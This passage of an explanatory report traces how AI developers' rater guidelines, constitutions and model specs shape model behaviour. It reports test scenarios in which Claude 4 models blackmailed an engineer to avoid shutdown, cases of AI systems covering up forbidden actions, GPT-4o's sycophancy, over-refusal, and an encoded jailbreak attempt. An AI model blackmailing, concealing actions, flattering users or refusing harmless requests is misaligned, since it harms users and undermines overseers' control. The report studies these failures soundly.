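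### Recovering principles from the labels

Researchers have tested part of this idea by trying to infer the principles behind comparisons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed a language model pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and asked it to suggest principles that would explain each choice. They grouped similar suggestions, tested how well each predicted the choices, and kept the best. A language model then used this short list, called a constitution, to try to reproduce the original choices.

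The researchers first tried to recover principles from artificial datasets whose rules they knew. One dataset had ten pairs for each of three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the original rules. This is good evidence that a model can infer simple rules from a few examples. But the researchers had created each pair to illustrate a particular rule, which made the task much easier than learning from real raters' comparisons.

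For real comparisons, the researchers used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people had judged each pair of answers. The language model already agreed with most of the human preferences, which left a constitution little room to improve its predictions, so the researchers made the test harder by reversing all the labels. With a constitution based on 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels in a separate test set, compared with 27% without it. In a larger test, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles therefore contained information about the choices but failed to predict more than a third of them.

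Clifford and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 with several newer language models and three datasets of human preferences. A language model using the recovered principles predicted 64.5% of choices in the test data, and refining the principles raised this only to 65.5%. Human choices are inconsistent, so no method could predict all of them.

Movva and colleagues looked for what predicted raters' choices without first asking a language model to explain them. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a small neural network to describe the differences between answers with 32 features, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model gave each feature a short description, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers measured how strongly each feature predicted the raters' choices.

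The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. On the remaining comparisons, the features achieved an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, while an ordinary reward model achieved 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The rest may include judgments that are hard to put into words, or patterns that the method missed.

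Some Community Alignment raters had written down why they preferred an answer. The researchers had not used these explanations to find the features, so they could check the features against them. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that didn't apply to the pair. Researchers can therefore recover some of the reasons behind choices from the labels, though far from reliably for any single choice.

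Recovering a principle doesn't prove that raters used it. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Some of the principles they recovered from AlpacaEval favored wordy or redundant answers, and they doubt that raters consciously preferred these. A company could use such a result to find an unwanted bias in its data, but an outsider couldn't treat the recovered list as a copy of the company's guideline.

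Movva and colleagues found that Anthropic's raters preferred refusals to answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, which fits Anthropic's instruction that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. They also found that the raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, although Anthropic's researchers had earlier defined a helpful assistant as one that asks for missing details. Someone with only the labels could recover both preferences, but couldn't tell that Anthropic had asked for the first or that the second went against its definition of helpfulness.

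## From documents for raters to documents for models, since December 2022

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic published a method in which a language model used written rules to make judgments that raters used to make. Over the next four years, Anthropic and OpenAI also began training models on the text of their rules, and Anthropic wrote a long document addressed to the model.

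### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant had become evasive because it was trained on raters' judgments of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using human comparisons, so it complied with most harmful requests.

First, the researchers had this model correct its own answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then tell it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. When they tell it to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking. The researchers did this four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and trained a new model on the rewritten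 answers.

Next, a model compared answers in place of the raters. The researchers gave it a conversation, two possible answers and a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. They recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, trained a reward model on those probabilities, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

Using the judge model's probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner, just as the Wikipedia researchers had got better results by using the share of raters who saw an attack. But when the judge model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The reward gap that minimizes the comparison loss is ln(0.6/0.4),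 or about 0.4, for a probability of 60% and about 4.6 for 99%, so the limit greatly reduced how much the policy could gain from any one judgment.

Raters still did much of the work:

| Part of the project | Supplied by people | Supplied by models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
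| Comparisons in the final tests | 18,409 | None |

In the final tests, raters found the new assistant less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, at a given level of helpfulness. It was also "virtually never evasive". But Anthropic had changed its instructions to raters, telling them to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older data came from raters without that instruction, so raters in the final tests penalized the older models for evasiveness that their training had rewarded. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better guideline rather than from replacing human judgments of harm in training.

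With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". It offered this kind of comfort to someone who had asked whether white people were superior. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the answers. If they had used human labels, they would have had to collect new ones to make this change.

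The researchers also argued that anyone can read a short list of principles, but that tens of thousands of labels are too many to summarize. They had chosen their own principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, though, and thought a larger group should rewrite them. The finished assistant did not have the list in its input. The researchers removed the critiques before training on the rewritten answers, and the reward model learned from answers and probabilities without the principle behind each one.

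### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The GPT-4 Technical Report describes giving a GPT-4 classifier an answer and a rubric written by people. The classifier labeled the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content or a safe answer to the request. During RLHF, OpenAI rewarded the model being trained for refusing harmful requests in the desired style and for not refusing innocent ones. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

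Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method further in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wrote that without precise instructions, raters' labels could make a model too cautious or judgmental. In one case, raters comparing answers about self-harm had favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such preferences, or changing the policy on refusals, could require expensive relabeling.

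Their solution was to break the desired behavior into short statements that a language model could check, such as whether an answer refuses the request or is judgmental. Sparrow's rule reward model had also read its rules, but it had needed thousands of raters' judgments to learn how to apply them. OpenAI's grader needed only a small set of human labels for tuning its prompts. The total reward was:

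total = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons for helpfulness. Each φ is the probability that a statement is true of the answer, and each w is that statement's weight. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial examples whose correct ranking they knew.

Suppose a user asks how to poison a colleague. In this invented example, refusing has a weight of 2, being judgmental has a weight of −1 and disallowed content has a weight of −3:

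| Answer | R | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Refuses with a lecture | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Refuses briefly and kindly | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.8 |

The human-trained reward model scores the instructions above both refusals, and the refusal that lectures above the one that doesn't. The rules reverse both rankings. OpenAI could make the model even less judgmental by changing that one weight, with no further work from raters.

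Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety labels. The model trained on human labels gave almost no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of the harmless requests. The model trained with rules made each kind of error about 3% of the time. On a score that combines the two measures, it reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human labels. The method suits refusals because people can list what a good refusal contains. Such a list is harder to write for a good essay, and the human-trained reward model still scored general helpfulness.

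### The Model Spec

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, combining documents it already used internally with newer work. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the Spec "as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers" working on RLHF, and to explore how far models could learn from the text directly. "Trainers" is another word for raters, so the first Model Spec was partly a public rater guideline.

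Its form suited that purpose. The announcement illustrated the rules with a user's message, an ideal response and a non-ideal one, much like a comparison with the reason attached. Refusing is ideal when a user wants tips for getting away with shoplifting, but non-ideal when a shop owner wants to know which methods to look out for. A rater who had only the two labels might not see why they differed, but the examples show that the user's stated purpose matters.

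OpenAI also decided that a developer's instructions take precedence when a user's conflict with them. For example, if a developer has set up the model as a math tutor that gives only hints, and a student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem, the model should still give only hints. InstructGPT's raters had often been unable to see such conflicts because they didn't know where a prompt came from.

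Other examples were more debatable. In one, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The ideal response first mentions the scientific consensus and then, when the user persists, says that everyone is entitled to their beliefs. The example illustrated a rule against trying to change anyone's mind. OpenAI asked for feedback on that rule in particular because it wasn't sure how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

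In February 2025 OpenAI released a longer version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the spec's section on staying in bounds as "fully covering" the reasons a model should refuse. A user whose request was refused could now look there for a matching reason and, if there was none, had good grounds for calling the refusal a mistake.

### Deliberative alignment

By then OpenAI had found a way to teach policy text to the model itself. Melody Guan and colleagues described it in *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), a paper on OpenAI's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The training had four steps:

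1. The researchers put the relevant safety policy in a model's input together with a user's prompt. The model wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, then an answer.
2. A judge model that also had the policy graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones.
3. They deleted the policy from the input and trained the model on what was left, so that it learned to recall the policy and reason from it.
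4. During reinforcement learning, a judge with the policy scored the model's answers. It did not see the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might have encouraged the model to write deceptive reasoning.

Nobody had to write or label example answers. In one case, a user asked in a simple letter-substitution code for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the message, recalled that the policy forbids helping with crime, and refused. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted more such tricks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

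Training on raters' comparisons had given GPT-4 no policy text to consult when it refused to help someone find cheap cigarettes. A model trained with deliberative alignment can recall the rule and any exceptions before it answers, but its memory may be wrong, and OpenAI has to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the method helps but is not a complete solution, because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

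### GPT-4o and the rule against flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy in the February version of the Model Spec, two months before the failure, so critics could point to it. People who complained in early 2023 that ChatGPT was politically biased had no published rule to cite. OpenAI says that one purpose of a public text is to help people tell bugs from intended behavior. The Model Spec served that purpose here, since hardly anyone had to argue about whether OpenAI wanted its model to flatter people.

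The rule didn't prevent the flattery, though. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. These users are in effect raters who have read no guideline, and they may well reward an answer for agreeing with them.

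Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of its tests before the launch measured sycophancy. Outsiders could see that the model was breaking a published rule, but they learned about the thumbs-up ratings and the missing test only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

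In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reported that newer models complied better, though part of the difference came from testing older models against more recent rules.

### A constitution addressed to Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes it as "written primarily for Claude" and as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Any other training or instructions are supposed to be consistent with it. If Anthropic keeps to this, a rater guideline that conflicts with the constitution needs correcting.

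Claude's new constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws* podcast episode). The earlier constitution focused on explicit principles, while the new one relies more on judgment in each situation and gives reasons for what Anthropic wants (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

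One of those reasons concerns how training generalizes. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Early versions of Anthropic's 2022 assistant had been too quick to recommend therapy.

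The constitution contains few firm rules. Lawfare counts seven absolute prohibitions, including bans on helping to create weapons of mass destruction and on undermining the oversight of AI. It also counts at least fourteen values, such as privacy and the rule of law, that Claude must weigh against one another and that Anthropic lists "in no particular order". Lawfare summarizes this approach as "Claude, weigh these, good luck", and objects that the values are distinctly Western. InstructGPT's raters made similar judgments on a smaller scale when they decided whether an output was "much" more helpful or only "slightly" less truthful. Anthropic's constitution leaves more of that weighing to the model.

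### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested whether explaining the rules to a model improves its behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations in which a model could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model reads emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed the engineer in this situation.

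The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's training data on being helpful, honest and harmless came from RLHF on ordinary chats, and none of it showed a model using tools such as email on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations like this, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

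They then trained Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across three such situations:

| Examples added to training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same kind, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
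| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite based on the constitution | 19% |

Training on examples that showed only good behavior helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. To get examples with more reasoning, the researchers added instructions when the model wrote them, such as to think carefully about its role and operate openly, and then deleted those instructions before training. They also tried choosing examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even worse than the basic filter, probably because that reward model was bad at scoring behavior in such situations.

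The advice examples were the least like the test, because the user had the dilemma and the model only had to give advice in a chat. They totaled 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like situations, and they also produced better results on a broader set of tests. In the last step of writing them, Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match. Most of the benefit disappeared without that step.

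These results suggest that the reasons matter, but they don't isolate their effect. A rewritten answer may also be clearer, more cautious or better informed, and any of these could have helped. The experiments used mainly small and medium-sized Claude models and covered only a few kinds of situation.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. In separate tests, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions that asked "what do you think", so they had not fully taken on the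 character in the text.

In December 2026 another Anthropic team was less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also listed recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because training on reasons can work better than training on behavior alone and still leave many situations in which the model doesn't act on those reasons.

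### OpenAI's text for human readers

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec's "primary audience is not the model but humans", including its own employees. It uses the text to decide what to train and test for, but the text doesn't describe all of its training or every internal policy. The opening statement of goals isn't a direct instruction to the model. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want a model to pursue that goal on its own initiative and decide whose instructions to ignore.

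It also explained why it still writes detailed rules when a capable model might work out good behavior from "be helpful and safe". A clever model can find the right answer in mathematics without many rules, but intelligence doesn't determine which trade-off to make when people disagree about values. A rule that short would leave the choice to the model and give the public nothing specific to debate.

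OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. When a model's behavior differs from the text, training may have failed or may simply not have caught up yet. Outsiders often can't tell which, so the document is less useful for holding the company to its word.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The model should above all be faithful to what people intend, but also minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The text now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", and OpenAI has dropped most of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI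 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The company is exploring new training methods for teaching these values but has not yet published results.

The new version covers working out what people want in much more detail. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's raters to infer a user's intention, and now GPT has to do this while it works, using earlier conversations and memories. It should point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that GPT can take a side when a user asks it to, but not because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

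In the blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in substance. He points out that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. A rater guideline with only easy examples has the same weakness. He also thinks the contrast with Anthropic has grown, because OpenAI still relies on rules of action and has removed or played down lines about kindness and loving humanity, a change he considers more than stylistic.

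Other developers have since published similar documents, including Microsoft in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun publishing them, with little independent guidance on how to write one.

### What raters do now

Raters still compare answers, but companies increasingly pay people with specialist knowledge to write rubrics and ideal answers, which a language model then uses for grading. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations from May 2025, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion was worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 decided which ones an answer met.

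Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain. A physician might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting they wait until morning. An answer that only tells them to call an ambulance earns 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%. Unlike a comparison, this score shows which criteria the answer met, so a physician who disagrees with it can see which criterion to change. But a mistaken criterion affects the score of every answer the model grades with it.

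HealthBench measures finished models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train them. A language model wrote the criteria for each question with the help of a reference answer, and another model used them to score answers from the model being trained. On HealthBench, the resulting model did up to about 30% better than one trained on a judge model's single overall score. Physicians' knowledge can influence such training through the reference answers, even if no physician rates the trained model's answers.

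The Chinese company Moonshot used rubrics in training its Kimi K2 model in 2025. The model compared its own answers using several lists of criteria, some written by people for particular kinds of request. One criterion forbade opening with praise for the user or the question. Human raters who like praise might have rewarded such an opening, but a model applying the criterion is supposed to mark it down.

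These papers show models taking over some kinds of rating much faster than others. By 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a model with written rules could replace most human judgments about harm and refusals, but both kept human comparisons for helpfulness in the same experiments. Rubrics have since extended model grading to medicine and other expert subjects. Still, Claude 4's alignment training in 2025 consisted mostly of standard RLHF data, and Lambert reports that leading companies continue to value human comparisons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what share of the judgments behind its current models comes from people.

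## Google's instructions to Bard and Gemini raters, since 2023

Google was paying thousands of people to rate search results long before it released its chatbot Bard in 2023, and it publishes the manual it gives them. But most of what outsiders know about its instructions for rating Bard and its successor, Gemini, comes from documents that contractors showed to reporters.

### The search manual

Copies of the search manual leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google released a 43-page abridgment in 2013 and the full text in 2015. The current edition, *General Guidelines* (Google, 2025), is 182 pages long. *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Google, 2023), an overview for the public, puts the number of raters at about 16,000. The raters work for outside vendors and must pass a test on the manual.

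Search raters mainly give two kinds of score. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, and Needs Met measures how useful a result is for a particular search. If someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman", a page about the Turkish city of Batman fails on Needs Met however good it is, because that person almost certainly wants the superhero. Google tells raters to apply its rules and to represent the people in their area, setting aside their own opinions and politics.

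The manual sets the highest standards for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously harm society or someone's health, finances or safety. Unlike music award winners, heart attack symptoms are a clear case, because even a mild inaccuracy could hurt someone.

Raters may release a task they can't judge, and "lack expertise" is one of the reasons they can select. Google's examples include searches about cortisol secretion, a Minecraft add-on and a Python programming tool.

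Google says in the manual that no single rating can move a page up or down. It uses the ratings to measure how well its search works and to give the search engine examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in 2023 that the company combines ratings into a score from 0 to 100. According to Rijo, Nayak estimated that losing all of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point.

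In a post about the manual's November 2023 update, Google (2023) said that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". Records from the US antitrust case against the company show that ratings can affect rankings indirectly, through a model trained on them, much as comparisons affect a chatbot through a reward model. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reports that this ranking model, RankEmbed BERT, was trained on 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores. In its ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) counts RankEmbed among the top-level signals that feed into a page's final score. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that the court documents may not describe how Google Search works today.

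### Three minutes to check an answer

Contractors began receiving AI tasks in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That July, the Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba described their instructions and working conditions in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023). In the instructions Alba quotes, raters were asked to judge helpfulness on six points, including how specific, up to date and coherent an answer was. Answers also weren't supposed to contain harmful, offensive or misleading content.

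Raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search". When they judged helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". Some tasks had a time limit of three minutes. The standard for checking facts was much looser than the one for LaMDA's groundedness ratings.

One example in the instructions was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Raters were to treat the error as minor in the context of the question. This is consistent with the search manual, since a wrong film date is about as harmless as a wrong award winner. But Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected that a chatbot that makes such errors seems to get details right when it doesn't. If raters overlook small errors, training a model on their ratings also does little to reduce them.

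Another example discussed evidence that a rater could use to work out the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A dosing error is much more dangerous than a wrong film date, and someone without medical training may not be able to tell in three minutes whether a source applies to the patient.

Other bad answers were easy to spot. When a user asked for words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w, the AI first suggested "wagon", which needs an n, and then offered "WOKE" 42 times. Any rater who could spell could mark that answer down, so a short time limit did little harm.

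Workers told Alba that they had minimal training and didn't know where their ratings went. Unlike the raters at OpenAI and Anthropic, they couldn't discuss difficult cases with Google and could reach it only through a comment box on each task. A rater who found a gap in the instructions probably had to decide alone how to handle it before time ran out on the task.

Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the data vendor Appen, said an automated system was warning raters not to take too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google also said some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead.

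Some of the work was writing answers rather than rating them. Employees of the consulting firm Accenture said they wrote answers for Bard, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare, and had to submit as many as possible each day. These answers resemble the demonstrations that OpenAI's raters wrote for InstructGPT, but the requirement to submit so many rewards speed more than care.

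### The rule against skipping

By late 2024, contractors at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, were rating Gemini's answers. Their guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. After seeing internal guidance, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had passed on a change from Google in December. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

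Raters could still skip a task, but only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and they needed to sign a special consent form to evaluate it. The first exception keeps broken tasks out of the data, and the second protects raters. Neither applies when a task is complete and harmless to read but the rater can't tell whether the answer is true.

One contractor had thought the purpose of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Whether skipping did so depends on what happened to the skipped tasks. According to Business Standard, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023, so it had some specialists who could have taken them. The reports don't establish whether skipped tasks went to those specialists, went to another generalist or were left unrated.

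There are good reasons to limit skipping. If raters skip most medical questions, Gemini gets little feedback on its medical answers, even on whether they are readable or address what the user asked. Most people who ask a chatbot medical questions have no medical training, so a rater without it is well placed to notice when an answer is incomprehensible. Raters may also skip difficult tasks to save time.

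Google nevertheless kept the option for search raters, whose manual still included the "lack expertise" reason in September 2025, nine months after the change for Gemini. Search raters can also rely partly on a website's reputation when they rate a page on an unfamiliar subject. A chatbot's answer may not name a source, so the rater's own knowledge matters more.

### Rating truthfulness without knowing the subject

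GlobalLogic's contractors rated truthfulness, among other qualities, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. The article gives a specialized cardiology question as an example of one that a rater could previously skip.

Suppose a user's father has a mechanical heart valve and takes warfarin, and the user asks whether his or her father can switch to apixaban, a newer blood thinner. Answer A, in neat bullet points, says yes and adds that apixaban doesn't require regular blood tests. Answer B, in one dense paragraph, says no because patients with mechanical valves have had more blood clots on apixaban than on warfarin. B is correct, and following A could cause a stroke.

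A rater with no medical training can usefully judge that both answers address the question and that A is easier to read. But the rater can't tell which answer is true, and a quick search might even make A look better, because its claim about blood tests is correct.

If the form requires a truthfulness score anyway, the rater may choose the middle of the scale or go by how convincing the answer sounds. Imagine that ten people score both answers from 1 to 5, and only two know enough cardiology to judge them. Those two give A a 1 and B a 5. The averages depend on what the other eight do:

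| What the other eight raters do | A's average for truthfulness | B's average for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the task | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Give both answers a 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Go by style, giving A a 4 and B a 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In the last case, eight people score one answer a point higher for its neat formatting, which cancels out the two who knew the subject and scored the other answer four points higher. The resulting "truthfulness" score no longer shows that one answer is dangerously wrong.

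The outcome could be worse if only one person rated each answer, as was usual for InstructGPT's comparisons. A rater chosen at random from this group would have a one in five chance of knowing which answer was right.

The required note could solve much of this problem. If Google ignored truthfulness scores from raters who said they lacked knowledge, the averages would return to 1.0 and 5.0. Google could still use all ten raters' opinions on style, so the new rule would produce more information than the old one. If Google treated all the scores alike, the new rule would make the data less accurate. Even if Google used the notes well, raters would have to recognize their own ignorance to write them, and someone who had just confirmed A's claim about blood tests might not think a note was necessary.

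### Google's reply

Google didn't deny the change, but a spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were being asked to rate only what they understood. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) attributes a company statement to Shira McNamara. In it, Google said that raters also gave feedback on style, format and other factors, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work.

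The point about style is a reasonable defense of asking generalists to rate part of an answer, but it doesn't explain what they should enter for truthfulness or what Google does with their notes.

The word "directly" also makes Google's statement ambiguous. In RLHF, ratings affect the policy only through the reward model, so the statement could be true whether or not Google trains reward models on these ratings. In 2023 Google had told Bloomberg that raters used a sliding scale to provide "more precise feedback to improve these models", and then that the ratings didn't directly affect the models' output. Google's similar statement about search ratings was compatible with using those ratings to train a ranking model.

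Even if Google used the ratings only for measurement, they could affect Gemini. Suppose Google tests two versions, one more accurate and the other better formatted. If raters without expertise give the better-formatted version higher truthfulness scores, Google may release the less accurate one. Ratings had influenced Meena in this indirect way.

Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether an answer is detailed enough and accurate with respect to information supplied in the input. It could show that Gemini had misread a cardiology article. It wouldn't test the answer about apixaban, because the user supplied no article, and it can't correct a bad truthfulness score.

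### Editing, layoffs and an automated rater

In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board, accusing GlobalLogic of illegally stopping workers from discussing their pay and firing one who started such conversations. According to Fortune (2025), the union said GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 employees who did "rating, labeling and training" for Google's AI products. If that description is right, at least some of the work was meant to change the models as well as measure them.

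That September, a rater told The Guardian about being pressured to work faster on subjects such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the rater imagined someone just diagnosed with the disease searching for the text the rater was editing. Google replied that raters provide outside feedback and don't directly affect its "algorithms or models".

Its reply addresses ratings better than editing. Deccan Herald, summarizing a report by the magazine WIRED, says one group of contractors mainly reviewed and edited Gemini's answers to make them accurate and natural-sounding. A corrected answer can serve as an example for the model to imitate. If Google trained Gemini on those edits, a contractor's mistake about chemotherapy could influence the model more than a single mistaken score would.

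More than 200 of these contractors lost their jobs in 2025. GlobalLogic called it a "ramp down" of the project, but many workers believed they were being punished for complaining about pay, according to Tom's Hardware. Two filed complaints with the labor board. Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions.

Some workers also feared that they were training their replacement. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train an automatic rater, though it was unclear whether it was ready to take over. Such a system would be a form of AI feedback that learned its standards from the human raters. If Google trained it on scores like those in the last row of the table, it would learn to rate the two answers about apixaban as equally truthful. It would then apply that standard to new answers, without the notes in which raters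 had admitted that they didn't know.

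## xAI's guidance to Grok's tutors, since 2023

Google's leaked instructions mostly concerned facts that raters had trouble checking. In documents that leaked in February 2025, xAI also told its raters, whom it calls "tutors", which political habits to look for. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and wanted its chatbot, Grok, to be an alternative to those he considered "woke". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* quotes his aim as "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and the business now calls itself SpaceXSI.

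### The training document

Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a general training document, which xAI was still using in early 2025, that listed ten principles for rating Grok's answers. One was "be unbiased". Others were that Grok should not "moralize, preach, or judge" or accept popular narratives without question.

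Tutors also had to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". xAI defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially racial and social justice, and warned that it had become "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was to avoid what xAI called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user raised them. xAI also suggested avoiding "activism" about politics and climate.

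Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". But it also wasn't supposed to say that both sides of an argument had merit "when, in fact, they do not". Other parts of the document were more conventional. For example, tutors had to flag answers that sexualized children, defamed someone or revealed Social Security numbers.

xAI included sample answers and labeled each one as a violation of its principles or as "a shining example of what Grok should be". Business Insider describes several of its verdicts:

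| Question or subject | xAI's guidance |
|---|---|
| Whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm | Say that misgendering can be "hurtful and disrespectful" but that the scale of harm is very different |
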